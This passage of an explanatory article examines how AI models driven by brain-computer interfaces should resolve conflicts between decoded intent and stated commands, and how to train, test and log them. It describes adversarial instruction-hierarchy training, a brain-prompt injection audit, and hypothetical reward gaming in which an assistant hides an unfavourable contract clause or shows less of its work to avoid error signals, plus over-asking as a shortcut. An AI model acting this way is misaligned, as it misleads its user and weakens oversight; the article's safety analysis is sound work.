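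A brochure from three national commissions for UNESCO also recommends that consumer devices have simple, accessible ways to opt out, and that states address the ethical questions raised by closed-loop environments. These principles concern consent to the technology, not which of two signals an assistant should follow. Still, a user can't reliably exercise a right to stop using a device at any time if he can do so only through a decoder that may misread him. This supports giving him a separate way to switch the assistant off, or an agreed and well-tested brain signal if he has no other way to communicate.

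### Applying the rules

An assistant can combine the rules because they address different questions. It would first follow any standing instruction that clearly covers the case. If there is none, it would pause at a deliberate stop signal, except in an emergency or during a step that is unsafe to interrupt. It would then act on the signals, ask the user or ignore the signals, depending on how reliable they are. If the user confirmed an answer, the assistant would follow it. The table shows how each rule would perform on its own.

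| Rule | Decoder error | Thought that isn't an order | Change of mind | Passing wish against settled wish | State altered by a device |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated command wins | Right, if the stated command came through correctly | Right | Right only if the stated command is the later one | Follows whichever wish he stated | Follows a command that the device may also have influenced |
| Confident decoded intent wins | Wrong if the decoder is confident | Wrong | Right only if the decoded wish is the later one | Follows whichever wish the decoder picked up | Acts on the altered wish |
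| Weigh by reliability | Gives the best guess | Answers the wrong question | Ignores which wish is later | Can't tell which wish is settled | Can't detect the influence |
| Decoded signal proposes, user decides | Catches the error if his answer is reliable | Right, if he can decline | Right, if he answers after changing his mind | Follows his wish when he answers | His answer may reflect the altered state |
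| Any stop signal wins | Safe if waiting is cheap | Right, if the other signal says stop | Wrong if he has since decided to go ahead | Favors whichever wish is to stop | Gains time if either signal says stop |
| Standing instruction decides | Helps if it requires confirmation | Right, if it requires an agreed "go" signal | Helps only if it says how he can revise an order | Right, if it still reflects his settled wish | Helps if it names an observable trigger |

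## Training an assistant to defer to its user

To train an assistant to follow such rules, developers need examples in which they know what the user meant. Nobody can observe that directly, so developers use substitutes, and each one biases what the assistant learns.

### Four substitutes for the missing label

The simplest substitute is to give the user a sentence to copy. This works well for training a decoder to recognize words, because the correct sentence is on the screen. But the user chooses neither the sentence nor when to start, so the recordings contain hardly any idle thoughts or changes of mind. An assistant trained only on them would learn to treat every decoded sentence as an order.

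In a cued choice, a signal tells the user which of several options to pick. *Gated Uncertainty-Aware Runtime Dual Invariants for Neural Signal-Controlled Robotics* (Kim and Parker Jones, 2025) uses recordings of nine people who saw an arrow and then imagined moving the left hand, the right hand, the feet or the tongue. The cued movement counts as the intended one. If someone misread the arrow and imagined moving the wrong hand, a decoder that correctly identified the imagined hand would be marked wrong.

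Later corrections come from real decisions, but users don't correct every error, and they sometimes disown actions they did order. Suppose 50 of 1,000 actions are wrong. If the user corrects 60% of those and disowns 2% of the 950 correct ones because he regrets them, the log would contain 30 real errors and 19 false ones. The total of 49 is close to the true count of 50, but 39% of the error labels are wrong.

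With a simulated user, the developer picks the user's hidden wish and a program produces the signals, so the label is correct by construction. But the simulated user hesitates and errs only in ways the developer thought of. If he always looks at "wait" when he has doubts, the assistant will learn that looking at "send" means he has no doubts.

Developers probably need to combine three sources of data. Copied sentences show which words a decoder confuses, simulation can turn those confusions into conflicts whose correct answers are known, and real corrections can show where the simulation is unrealistic.

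### How models learn to rank instructions

Language-model developers already train models on conflicting instructions, though these come from sources of different rank. In 2024 Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the instruction hierarchy, in which the model provider's system message outranks the user's message, which outranks text returned by tools such as a search engine. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), they trained GPT-3.5 on artificial conflicts.

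Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule formally. B₀ is the set of all possible responses, and Cᵢ is the set that source i would accept, counting from the highest rank down. After each source, the remaining set is

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if at least one response is in both sets

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, otherwise

An instruction therefore narrows the choice if it is compatible with everything above it, and otherwise has no effect.

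The training tasks are simple, such as keeping a PIN secret, so that a short program can score each response. A second model writes lower-ranking messages to make the model being trained break the rule, then tests and revises them. Reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behavior more likely, then trains the first model to resist. The training raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against human attackers who adapted to its answers, its score rose from 63.8% to 88.2%.

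A model could also keep the PIN safe by refusing every request that mentions one, so Guo and colleagues added harmless requests that look forbidden and counted refusal as a failure. The trained model scored 100% on these, up from 79%, although a separate measure of how much users like its style fell from 0.46 to 0.40. An assistant for BCI users could take a similar shortcut by asking about everything.

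Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, extended the hierarchy to as many as 12 levels by labelling each instruction with a rank. The frontier models of April 2026 completed only about 40% of the tasks. However, breaking one instruction fails the whole task, so a model that followed each of six instructions 86% of the time, independently, would also score about 40%. Another result is more worrying for BCIs: changing only the format of the labels lowered the scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by more than 8%.

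In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, a recent paper, Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues train the model to reason about how a request relates to higher-ranking instructions before it answers. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, by Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), describes a method that requires no training. It edits values the model stores as it reads the prompt, strengthening the influence of high-ranking parts and weakening that of conflicting parts. In controlled tests, this raised compliance with the higher-ranking instruction from under 18% to as much as 92%.

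### A source that is uncertain rather than untrusted

The instruction hierarchy is designed for sources whose words are clear but whose authority is limited. A decoder passes on the words of the person in charge but may get them wrong. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) treats whether a model satisfies an instruction separately from which instruction prevails in a conflict. With a decoder, the assistant also has to work out whether the person gave an instruction and what it was.

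Decoded text therefore needs its own category, one that carries the user's full authority but explicitly marks the wording as uncertain. If it were entered as a user message, the model would take the wording as certain. Training like Guo's also teaches the model to ignore instructions in tool results that conflict with higher-ranking ones, so if decoded text were entered as a tool result, the assistant could treat the orders of a user who can communicate only through his decoder as an attack.

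The rule for conflicts would also have to change. If the man selling his house looks at "wait" and gaze ranks higher, Guo's formula discards "send it" completely, whether the decoder was 51% or 99.9% sure. An assistant for BCI users should keep the losing signal as evidence, since it may be a reason to ask the user. The assistant should also take the size of the difference into account. In one of Zhang's formats, an instruction labelled 82 beats one labelled 61 exactly as it would beat one labelled 81, but an assistant should act differently when a decoder is 82% sure than when it is 61% sure.

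The assistant should remain somewhat distrustful, because speech the user only hears, such as a voice on the radio, could reach it labelled as the user's own.

### A possible training procedure

For each decoded phrase, the assistant would receive the source, the time, the probability and the next most likely wordings, for example "speech decoder, 'do send' 77%, 'don't send' 23%". It would also receive the stated command, the measured error rate of the channel that carried the command, and any standing instructions. Zhang and colleagues have tested labels for rank, but using labels for probability is an extrapolation. The models' sensitivity to format suggests that they would need a lot of training with probability labels.

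Developers would build examples of each kind of conflict: decoder errors, thoughts that weren't orders, changes of mind, passing wishes that conflict with settled ones, and states altered by a device. The same pair of signals has to appear with different causes and right answers. If "send it" paired with a look at "wait" always meant that the user wanted to wait, the assistant would learn to wait in every conflict. Some examples should include a clue, such as a wrong price in the draft, and others should have none, so that asking the user is the only sensible choice.

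Next, a program would score what the assistant does. For a payment, the losses in seconds of the user's time could be:

| | User meant the order | User didn't mean it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 0 | 18,000 |
| Ask | 5 | 5 |
| Wait | 60 | 0 |

The reward is the negative of the loss. Because a question takes five seconds even when the user did mean the order, needless questions reduce the reward, as do wrong actions. Waiting here means doing nothing unless another signal arrives. It is the best choice when the phrase was probably stray brain activity.

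Finally, reinforcement learning would train the assistant on these scores while a second model kept producing harder conflicts. Guo and colleagues have tested this kind of training for conflicts between ranks, where the right response is fixed in advance. Using it to teach an assistant whether to act, ask or wait when brain signals are uncertain is an extrapolation.

If a developer simplifies the scores by deducting 1 point for any wrong action and 0.1 for any question, the assistant will score best by acting whenever it is more than 90% sure, whatever the action. With a decoder that is right 92% of the time, it would make payments without asking. Gravity-weighted training treats violations of higher-ranking rules as more severe, and a BCI assistant would similarly need its penalties weighted by the harm an action can do.

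Realistic scores create a different problem, because they set a threshold that is hard to learn. With the losses in the table, the assistant should pay without asking only if it is at least 99.97% sure, which allows one wrong payment in 3,600. It would need many thousands of payment examples to learn to distinguish that error rate from one in 1,000. It seems safer to have the model estimate what the user meant and ordinary code apply the threshold, since engineers can inspect the code.

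### GUARDIAN and the decoder's confidence

Kim and Parker Jones built a separate check of this kind, called GUARDIAN, for brain-controlled robots. It sits between the decoder and the robot and halts the robot when the evidence is weak. The decoder assigns a probability p to each of four actions: grasp, release, move and rotate. Because decoders are often overconfident, GUARDIAN blends each probability with an even guess:

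p′ = αp + (1 − α)/4

With α = 0.8, a confidence of 90% becomes 77%. GUARDIAN then computes the entropy of the four blended probabilities, scaled so that 0 means certainty and 1 means all four actions are equally likely. It halts the robot if the result is 0.75 or more. It also halts if muscle activity contaminates the signal, if the decoder's first choice keeps changing, or if the planned movement is impossible or unsafe.

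The researchers tested GUARDIAN on recorded EEG with four decoders that were right only 27% to 46% of the time, where chance is 25%. They report that GUARDIAN made the correct decision, halting wrong actions and allowing right ones, on 94% to 97% of trials. It halted 52% to 71% of trials. When confidence was the only check, 71% to 78% of decisions were correct.

A monitor that always halted would be correct whenever the decoder was wrong, which was 73% of trials for the weakest decoder. Confidence alone scored 74% with that decoder, so it was barely better than always halting.

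GUARDIAN's design is more useful than its reported results. The result for the full system is hard to explain, because a decoder that is right 27% of the time is practically guessing, and GUARDIAN would have to identify which guesses were right. The published settings don't fit the results either. Even if the decoder with an α of 0.5 were completely certain, the blended probabilities would be 62.5% for one action and 12.5% for each of the others, which gives an entropy of 0.77. GUARDIAN should then have halted every trial, but it reportedly halted 68%.

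The recordings also show why a developer can't assume that a decoder's confidence matches its accuracy. Outputs to which the same decoder assigned about 94% confidence were right only 35% of the time. A decoder is calibrated if outputs with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Blending lowers every confidence but leaves the order of the outputs unchanged, so it can't separate right outputs from wrong ones. Kim and Parker Jones also tried a standard method of rescaling confidence, which reduced the average calibration error by about 30% but left it large. An assistant that relies on a threshold of 99.97% would need a decoder with far better calibration, measured on the assistant's own user.

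### Whether a more successful assistant is more deferential

Unlike GUARDIAN, which can only stop an action, an AI copilot helps complete it. Engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), published two copilots in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in September 2025. A cap records EEG, and a decoder turns it into movements of a cursor or a robotic arm. The copilots infer the user's goal from the decoded movements and their context, including camera images for the arm, and help the user reach it. UCLA Samueli Newsroom's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes custom decoding algorithms but not how the engineers trained the copilots.

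Three people without motor impairments and one man with paralysed legs took part. In one task they moved a cursor to eight targets and held it on each for half a second. In the other they used the arm to move four blocks to set positions. According to Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis*, the copilot raised cursor performance 3.9-fold for the paralysed man and 2.1-fold for the others. He moved the blocks in about six and a half minutes with help and couldn't complete the task without it.

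Eduardo Fernández, a bioengineer who wasn't involved in the study, says in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* that the approach reduces mental effort without taking control from the user. He also points out that the study had only one patient and that its tasks were not designed to resemble daily life.

The results can't show whether users keep control, because the experimenters set the goals. Nobody in the study wanted to leave a block where it was or move the cursor to an empty part of the screen. Suppose that in daily life 95% of a user's goals are ones the copilot can predict. Without help, he achieves 60% of his goals of either kind. With help, he achieves 95% of the predictable ones but only 10% of the others, because the copilot keeps pulling him towards a likely target. His overall success rises from 60% to 91%, even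 though his success at the unusual goals, where deference matters most, falls from 60% to 10%.

Users may also value control for its own sake. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* cites evidence that highly autonomous systems can outperform direct brain control even though users prefer more control. *Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs) for daily activities*, a 2026 editorial, emphasises that more autonomy can greatly reduce a user's workload without loss of accuracy. Both can be true, and the same person may want help picking up a cup but not writing to his family. Shared control also comes in degrees. In the mildest form that *A Comprehensive Review of Endogenous EEG-Based BCIs for Dynamic Device Control* describes, the system only passes sensor information to the user. An assistant working this way would point out that a price in a draft looks wrong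 and leave the rest to the user.

### Error responses as a reward

Error-related potentials, the brain's responses to apparent mistakes, are an attractive training signal because the user doesn't have to rate anything. In Suzie Kim's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, a simulated robot arm receives a reward of 1 − p at each step, where p is the decoded probability of an error response. Combined with rewards for success and penalties for collisions, this trained the arm about as well as a detailed hand-designed reward.

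Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, varied how much the brain signal counts. The total reward at each step was

reward = task reward + w(0.5 − p)

The arm had to carry an object past obstacles. Without the brain signal (w = 0), it succeeded 22% of the time. Success peaked at 37% with w = 0.3, then fell to 14% with w = 0.5, where the arm also had the fewest collisions on average. The rates varied widely around these averages, so chance may explain some of the differences. Kim and colleagues suggest that a strong weight amplifies noise in the signal and makes the arm overly cautious. Another possible explanation is that the formula gives the arm 0.4w at every step when it does nothing alarming (p = 0.1), so with a large enough w the arm may gain more by delaying than by finishing.

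Both studies used earlier EEG recordings of 12 people watching a real robot. These people never saw the simulated arm, so the recordings can't contain a judgement of what it did. The experiments show that a noisy error signal can speed up learning, but not that a robot learned what a particular person wanted. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025) explores an additional signal, changes in blood flow measured with light, which might help where EEG is unreliable.

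With a real user, the reward could distort the assistant's behavior more seriously. Error responses depend on what a person expects, so an assistant rewarded for avoiding them would learn to avoid surprising its user. Suppose it notices that the buyer's offer has an unfavorable clause. Telling the man might raise p to 0.7 and earn −0.2, before weighting, while saying nothing might leave p at 0.1 and earn 0.4. The reward therefore favors saying nothing, even though he would be better off knowing about the clause.

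The assistant could also get more reward by showing the user less of what it does, or by doing only what he is used to. Even frequent mistakes could help it, since error responses shrink when errors are common. These predictions follow from how the reward works. The robot experiments couldn't have revealed such effects, because the arm had no observer whose expectations it could change. It would be safer to use the signal to prompt a question and base the reward on the user's answer. Keeping him calm would then not increase the assistant's reward.

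### Drifting towards what is easy to decode

*Continuous Three-Dimensional Control of a Virtual Helicopter* describes how a BCI adapts to its user while the user continually adapts to the BCI. This co-adaptation often helps. The review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* cites an experiment with ten participants in which a decoder that learned from error responses became about 20% more accurate over six hours.

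But accuracy can also rise without any improvement in the decoder, because the user stops giving answers that it often gets wrong. Suppose someone answers invitations with "yes" or "rather not", and the decoder gets 95% of the first and 70% of the second right. If he uses each answer half the time, as he wants to, accuracy is 82.5%. If he gets tired of repeating himself and says "yes" 80% of the time, accuracy rises to 90%, but he accepts invitations he wanted to decline.

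A decoder that learns from his habits can make this worse. Suppose he has difficulty attempting "rather not", and the brain signal alone makes it only twice as likely as "yes". If he uses both answers equally often, the decoder gives "rather not" a 67% probability and outputs it. If he uses it only 30% of the time, the language model gives "yes" a 70% probability before the brain signal is considered, and the final probability of "rather not" drops to 46%. The system then outputs "yes", which gives him another reason to stop trying and gives the decoder another example of him saying "yes".

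The assistant can add to the drift by the questions it asks. If its training penalises questions that take a long time to answer, it may learn to offer "send" and "wait", which decode reliably, and leave out "ask for more time", which doesn't. Developers could counter this by always including "something else" among the options, and by regularly recording the user as he copies phrases he has stopped using. They also shouldn't take the fact that he uses a phrase less often as evidence that he no longer wants to say it.

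## Testing whether the assistant follows the user

To show that an assistant trained to defer to its user does so, developers need evidence that the decoder reads the user correctly, that the words it outputs are the user's and not the language model's, and that the assistant resolves conflicts as its rule requires. A system can meet one of these requirements and fail the others. Suppose a paralysed man asks his carer to turn him over at ten every night. A language model that has adapted to this habit may output the request at ten whether or not he tries to say it. An accuracy test would count the output as correct on most nights, but the words wouldn't be his. An assistant could also follow its conflict rule perfectly while acting on text that has nothing to do with its user.

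### Questions that only the user can answer

Speech therapists had to ask whose words they were reading long before language models existed. In facilitated communication, a facilitator supports the hand, wrist or elbow of a disabled person who points to letters on a keyboard or board. People with autism seemed to type fluent sentences this way, though nobody had thought they could read. According to the systematic review *Facilitated communication and authorship* (2014), the method's validity depends on whether the disabled person or the facilitator is the author.

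Researchers tested whether facilitators were following users by giving the two different information. In 1993, one team tested the 12 most competent users in an institutional autism program and nine facilitators. Each user saw a picture of a familiar object and typed its name with a facilitator's help. On some trials the facilitator saw a different picture, and on those trials the only pictures named correctly were the ones the facilitator saw. The facilitators were choosing the words without knowing it. Another team kept facilitators from knowing the questions and found no unexpected literacy in any of 21 people, even after 20 hours of training.

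In *Facilitated Communication* (2018), the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association calls the technique discredited and warns that it has led to false allegations of sexual abuse and can delay access to methods that work. Hemsley, Bryant and colleagues reviewed research from 2014 to 2018 in *Systematic review of facilitated communication 2014–2018 finds no new evidence* and found no evidence in it that disabled people write the messages produced with the technique.

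A language model that completes a weak brain signal can have the same effect as a facilitator, and it may also have the user's calendar and old emails to guess from. Testers can adapt the 1993 method by showing one price to the man selling his house and putting another in the assistant's files. If he tries to dictate the price he saw and the draft contains the other one, the assistant took it from the files. In a simpler test, he identifies a picture chosen at random from four and hidden from the assistant and the staff. Over ten rounds, guessing would produce seven or more correct answers only about once in 285 tests. Harrell's copying tests, with more than 99% of words correct, provide similar evidence, because the decoder has no access to the sentence on his screen.

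Questions with known answers are not enough if the analysis is unsound. Chaudhary, Xia and colleagues (2017), in *Brain-Computer Interface-Based Communication in the Completely Locked-In State*, reported that four people with advanced ALS had learned to answer yes-or-no questions through changes in blood oxygen in the brain. Two were completely locked in and two were close to it. The design included a suitable check, since some of the questions had known answers, but a later reanalysis of the data did not reproduce the result.

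Allegations from a whistleblower at the University of Tübingen led the German Research Foundation (DFG), which had funded the work, to investigate. DFG's *Scientific Misconduct* reports three cases of misrepresentation in the 2017 paper and a related 2019 paper, and sanctions against Chaudhary and the senior researcher, Niels Birbaumer. A university commission separately criticised selective data collection, missing data and undisclosed scripts, according to Discover's *The Fall of Niels Birbaumer*. The journal retracted the 2017 paper (*Retraction*, 2019). According to Scientific American, Birbaumer told reporters that he stood by his studies. He and the DFG settled their legal dispute in 2022, and the DFG says its decision remains largely intact (DFG, 2022).

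Chaudhary and Birbaumer later worked with implanted electrodes, which record a much clearer signal. *Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient* (Chaudhary, Vlachos and colleagues, 2022) describes training one patient to spell by giving him sound feedback on his brain activity. He had to make each selection twice, once to identify a letter or group of letters and once to confirm it (*Brain Function, Learning, and Role of Feedback in Complete Paralysis*). He spelled words correctly on 44 of 107 days, at about one character a minute, according to the medical news site MDedge. He also suggested improvements to the device, and an unexpected message like that is better evidence that he wrote it than a "yes" would be. But spelling "wait" would take him about four minutes, so an assistant would have to hold an email at least that long for him to stop it.

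### Fluent text from noise

Private questions take up the user's time, but developers can run another test without him. They replace the brain recordings with meaningless numbers and check whether fluent text still appears. Jo, Yang and colleagues did this in *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (2024), using models meant to turn EEG into the sentences that people were reading. They trained each model on either EEG or random numbers, then tested it on both. They scored the output with BLEU-1, which is roughly the percentage of output words that also occur in the correct sentence. A model based on the language model BART scored 13.7 when trained and tested on EEG, and 14.2 when trained and tested on random numbers.

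Earlier work had reported scores near 40 because researchers used teacher-forcing, which means they gave the model the correct previous word at each step of the test. No decoder has that word in real use. With teacher-forcing, the model scored 39.3 on EEG and 39.7 on random numbers. Without it, when someone read a lukewarm film review, the model produced "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946."

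Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, tested eight models on the same public recordings and also found no reliable difference between EEG and noise. They then recorded people silently recalling the same sentences up to 16 times over four days. On these new recordings, they measured how well each model's numerical representation of the EEG correlated with that of the sentence. Real EEG scored between 9% and 17%, and noise between 1% and 7%. This suggests that EEG carries some information about the sentence, but not that a model can write the sentence out. The noise control is also doubtful, because all eight models' noise scores on the new recordings match those on the old ones to two decimal places. The researchers may not have run the control separately for the new recordings.

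Magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head, has produced stronger results. *Unlocking Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (Jayalath, Landau and Parker Jones, 2025) reported the first system without surgery to beat random baselines on all the standard measures. The system decoded the words of audiobooks a person was hearing, but its word error rate was still 88%. It built on d'Ascoli and colleagues' method of decoding all the words of a sentence together.

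A year later, *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (Jayalath and Parker Jones, 2026) showed that most of this method's advantage didn't depend on brain activity. The method cuts the recording into three-second pieces, one starting at each word. Neighbouring pieces overlap, so the network can infer the time between the starts of two words and therefore roughly how long the first one was. Since "the" is usually shorter than "yesterday", duration alone narrows the options. On the 50 most frequent words, the decoder was 22.3% accurate with real recordings and 22.0% with an artificial signal cut up the same way.

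When Jayalath and Parker Jones generated separate noise for each piece, which removed the overlap, accuracy fell to 5.8%. If they had run only this noise test, an accuracy of 22.3% would have looked like proof of brain decoding. Testers should therefore use noise that copies everything about the real input, including timing, except the brain activity.

Jayalath and Parker Jones then repaired the decoder by making it process each word separately. They tested it on 100 short requests that a patient might make, using a 92-word vocabulary and five recordings of each word.

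| Input | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 73.8% |
| Noise and language model | 97.1% |
| Brain recordings from the wrong words and language model | 88.3% |
| Correct brain recordings alone | 74.3% |
| Correct brain recordings and language model | 36.6% |

The last result is good evidence that the brain recordings contribute. The fairest comparison is with the language model alone, because noise makes the model's guesses worse and so exaggerates the benefit of real recordings. Describing the patient-care setting in the language model's prompt also reduced the error rate from 55.2% to 36.6%. Such a prompt might help less, or even increase errors, when a patient wants to say something unusual.

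This decoder is still far from being able to command an assistant, because the person was listening rather than trying to speak and the system received each word's start time. Yang and Duan (2026), in *Technical Report on RUNE*, have since improved word ranking from MEG, with the correct word in the top ten 64% of the time on average, about 17 percentage points more often than with an earlier system. Part of the gain came from correcting errors in the training and evaluation code, which is a good reason for testers to publish their own code.

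Developers should run the noise test on the whole assistant system, because an agent can turn gibberish into a plausible request. They could feed the system artificial noise, then recordings of the user resting or listening to the radio, and count how often it asks a question or acts.

### Staging a conflict

Testers can begin checking the conflict rule without brain recordings by writing inputs in the format the decoder would use. They first keep the stated command fixed, with the man's gaze always selecting "wait", and vary the decoded signal: nothing, "send" at 60%, 95% and 99.9% confidence, and "wait" at 95%. They then fix the decoded signal at "send" with 80% confidence and vary the stated command between "send", "wait" and nothing. For each combination, they record whether the assistant acts, asks or stops.

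They repeat all eight combinations for four actions for which a mistake would do different amounts of harm, such as opening a web page, writing to a friend, making a payment and calling a carer. The pattern across the resulting 32 cases matters more than any single answer. If the assistant's response never changes with the decoded signal, it is ignoring what may be a user's only means of communication. If it treats making a payment like opening a web page, it is ignoring how much harm a mistake could do. If it asks a question in all 32 cases, it will rarely do anything wrong but will exhaust its user.

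Live trials come next, because written inputs can't show whether the decoder's confidence is accurate. A tester could privately tell the participant to attempt "send it" while looking at "wait", or to begin a command and then cancel it. The tester then compares the assistant's response with those instructions. The assistant's tools should be dummies, so that a mistaken payment moves no money. Staging a change of mind lets the tester know what the participant was supposed to want, though it isn't quite the same as a real one.

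Testers also need to repeat the trials on different days, when the user is rested and when he is tired, and before and after recalibration. Zhang, Bao and colleagues found that two EEG recordings from one person were more alike if they were made on the same day, but only slightly more alike if the person had the same sentence in mind. A system that passes on Monday may therefore receive quite different signals on Thursday. Any update to the decoder or the language model is also a reason to test again.

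### How many trials are enough

Suppose that an assistant fails in a share p of conflicts and that the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in n trials is then

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the assistant's true failure rate is p = 0.001, the chance of seeing no failures in n = 3,000 independent trials is about 5%. Testers who see none can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. In general, showing that the rate is below p takes about 3/p trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, testers need about 4,750 trials in total to support the same 1-in-1,000 claim.

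Showing that an assistant stays within the limit of one wrong payment in 3,600 would take about 10,800 trials without a failure. At 30 seconds each, that is 90 hours of a user's time. Developers can run this many simulated conflicts, but these test only how the assistant applies the rule. A realistic plan might combine them with 300 live trials, which could at best show that the live failure rate is below about 1%.

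The limit also applies only to the mix of conflicts in the test. If 50 of the 3,000 trials involve payments, the failure rate for payments could still be almost 6%. A large number of trials also doesn't make up for a small number of days. If failures cluster on days when the signal is poor, then even after 30 days without a bad one, nearly one day in ten could still be bad.

### What the log must contain

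After a failure, investigators need to reconstruct what happened. Tai (2026), in *Brain-Prompt Injection*, audited a BCI agent using 5,400 EEG recordings from 60 people who moved or imagined moving their left or right fist. The agent could perform only harmless cursor actions. Tai proves that if a log leaves out certain facts, a safe case and an unsafe one can produce the same entry. For example, if the log shows only that the decoder output "send" and the email went out, nobody can tell whether the man confirmed it. In simplified form, Tai's log records:

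- the command the person was supposed to give, which testers know in a staged trial
- the source of any other text that influenced the assistant
- what each decoder output, in normal conditions and under test
- the rule in force
- the action the assistant chose, and whether it carried it out
- whether the user confirmed, with the confirmation decoder's score and the threshold it had to reach

When decoded intent conflicts with a stated command, the log should also include the command, the time of each signal and the decoder's next most likely wordings. Storing the neural evidence separately from the language model's prediction would help investigators see which one determined the decoder's wording.

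Tai also tested a confirmation channel that used a second EEG recording and a separately trained decoder. The channel approved an action only if the decoder's score reached a threshold. Tai set the threshold using recordings of people who had meant something else, so that only a chosen share of these recordings should pass by mistake.

| Unwanted actions approved | Genuine requests approved |
|---|---|
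| 0% | 6.0% |
| 0.4% | 15.0% |
| 5.3% | 33.5% |
| 11.9% | 45.2% |

Tai's abstract gives a false positive rate of 0% at a true positive rate of 15.0%, but the detailed results put that false positive rate at 0.4%. Neither end of the range would suit an assistant that sends email. At a true positive rate of 15%, a user would need nearly seven attempts on average to get a genuine request approved. If the assistant also allowed seven attempts at confirming an unwanted action, the chance of approving it would rise from 0.4% to nearly 3%. At 45.2%, the user would need only about two attempts, but the channel would approve roughly one unwanted action in eight.

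Even the 0% is uncertain, because the true rate could be about 0.5% and still produce no mistakes in 800 trials. Each person was recorded on a single day, so the recordings can't show how drift would affect the threshold. A better decoder helped only slightly, approving 9.8% of unwanted actions and 46.8% of genuine requests at the loosest setting. Two decoders that read the same signal can agree and both be wrong, so confirmation should come from a separate signal.

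Mathematical guarantees have a similar weakness, because they cover only the property they state. In *When Certificates Fail*, Bindra (2026) examined a guarantee that limits how far a decoder's output can move when its input changes slightly. The guarantee held for all nine people tested, yet small worst-case changes to the input reduced the decoder's accuracy by 25.7%.

### Who may read the log

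A log detailed enough to explain a mistake also compromises the user's privacy. Bindra identified people from the numerical summaries that EEG decoders produce for other tasks 48.1% of the time, compared with 6.7% for guessing, so removing the user's name doesn't make the log anonymous. A speech decoder's log may also contain words that the user thought but chose not to say.

The user has the strongest claim to see the log and to decide who else can. But a paralysed user may need a carer or spouse to open it, and that person might then read something about themselves. So it would be sensible to keep a plain record of commands and actions separate from the neural recordings and unused text, with different permissions for each.

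The developer needs some recordings to find faults in the decoder, but it also has an interest in blaming the user for mistakes. The retracted study shows why independent investigators need access to the data and the scripts. As a compromise, an auditor could send an analysis program to the user's device and receive only totals, such as how often the assistant acted, asked or stopped when the decoded intent and the stated command conflicted. This protects the user's thoughts, but the auditor has to trust that the device analysed the complete log.

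Staged trials avoid much of the problem because the testers supply the messages. Checking the conflict rule may not require neural data. Tai sent a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, only decoded labels, written contexts and policy settings. The model's choices matched a fixed reference rule in 97.5% of 144,000 cases, though these cases came from only 480 calls and are not independent trials. Such a test can't show whether the labels reflected what a person meant.

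A dispute over a real action is harder. If the man denies that he accepted the buyer's offer, he could release only the minute of recordings around the email. But he could choose to do so only when the recordings help him, and the buyer has no right to search his brain activity for evidence that he accepted. Investigators may need to examine the thoughts around "send it" to learn whether it was an order or a private thought, and he has most reason to keep those thoughts private. A separate "go" signal would reduce this conflict because the device could store the signal and the exact text he approved, and delete the rest.
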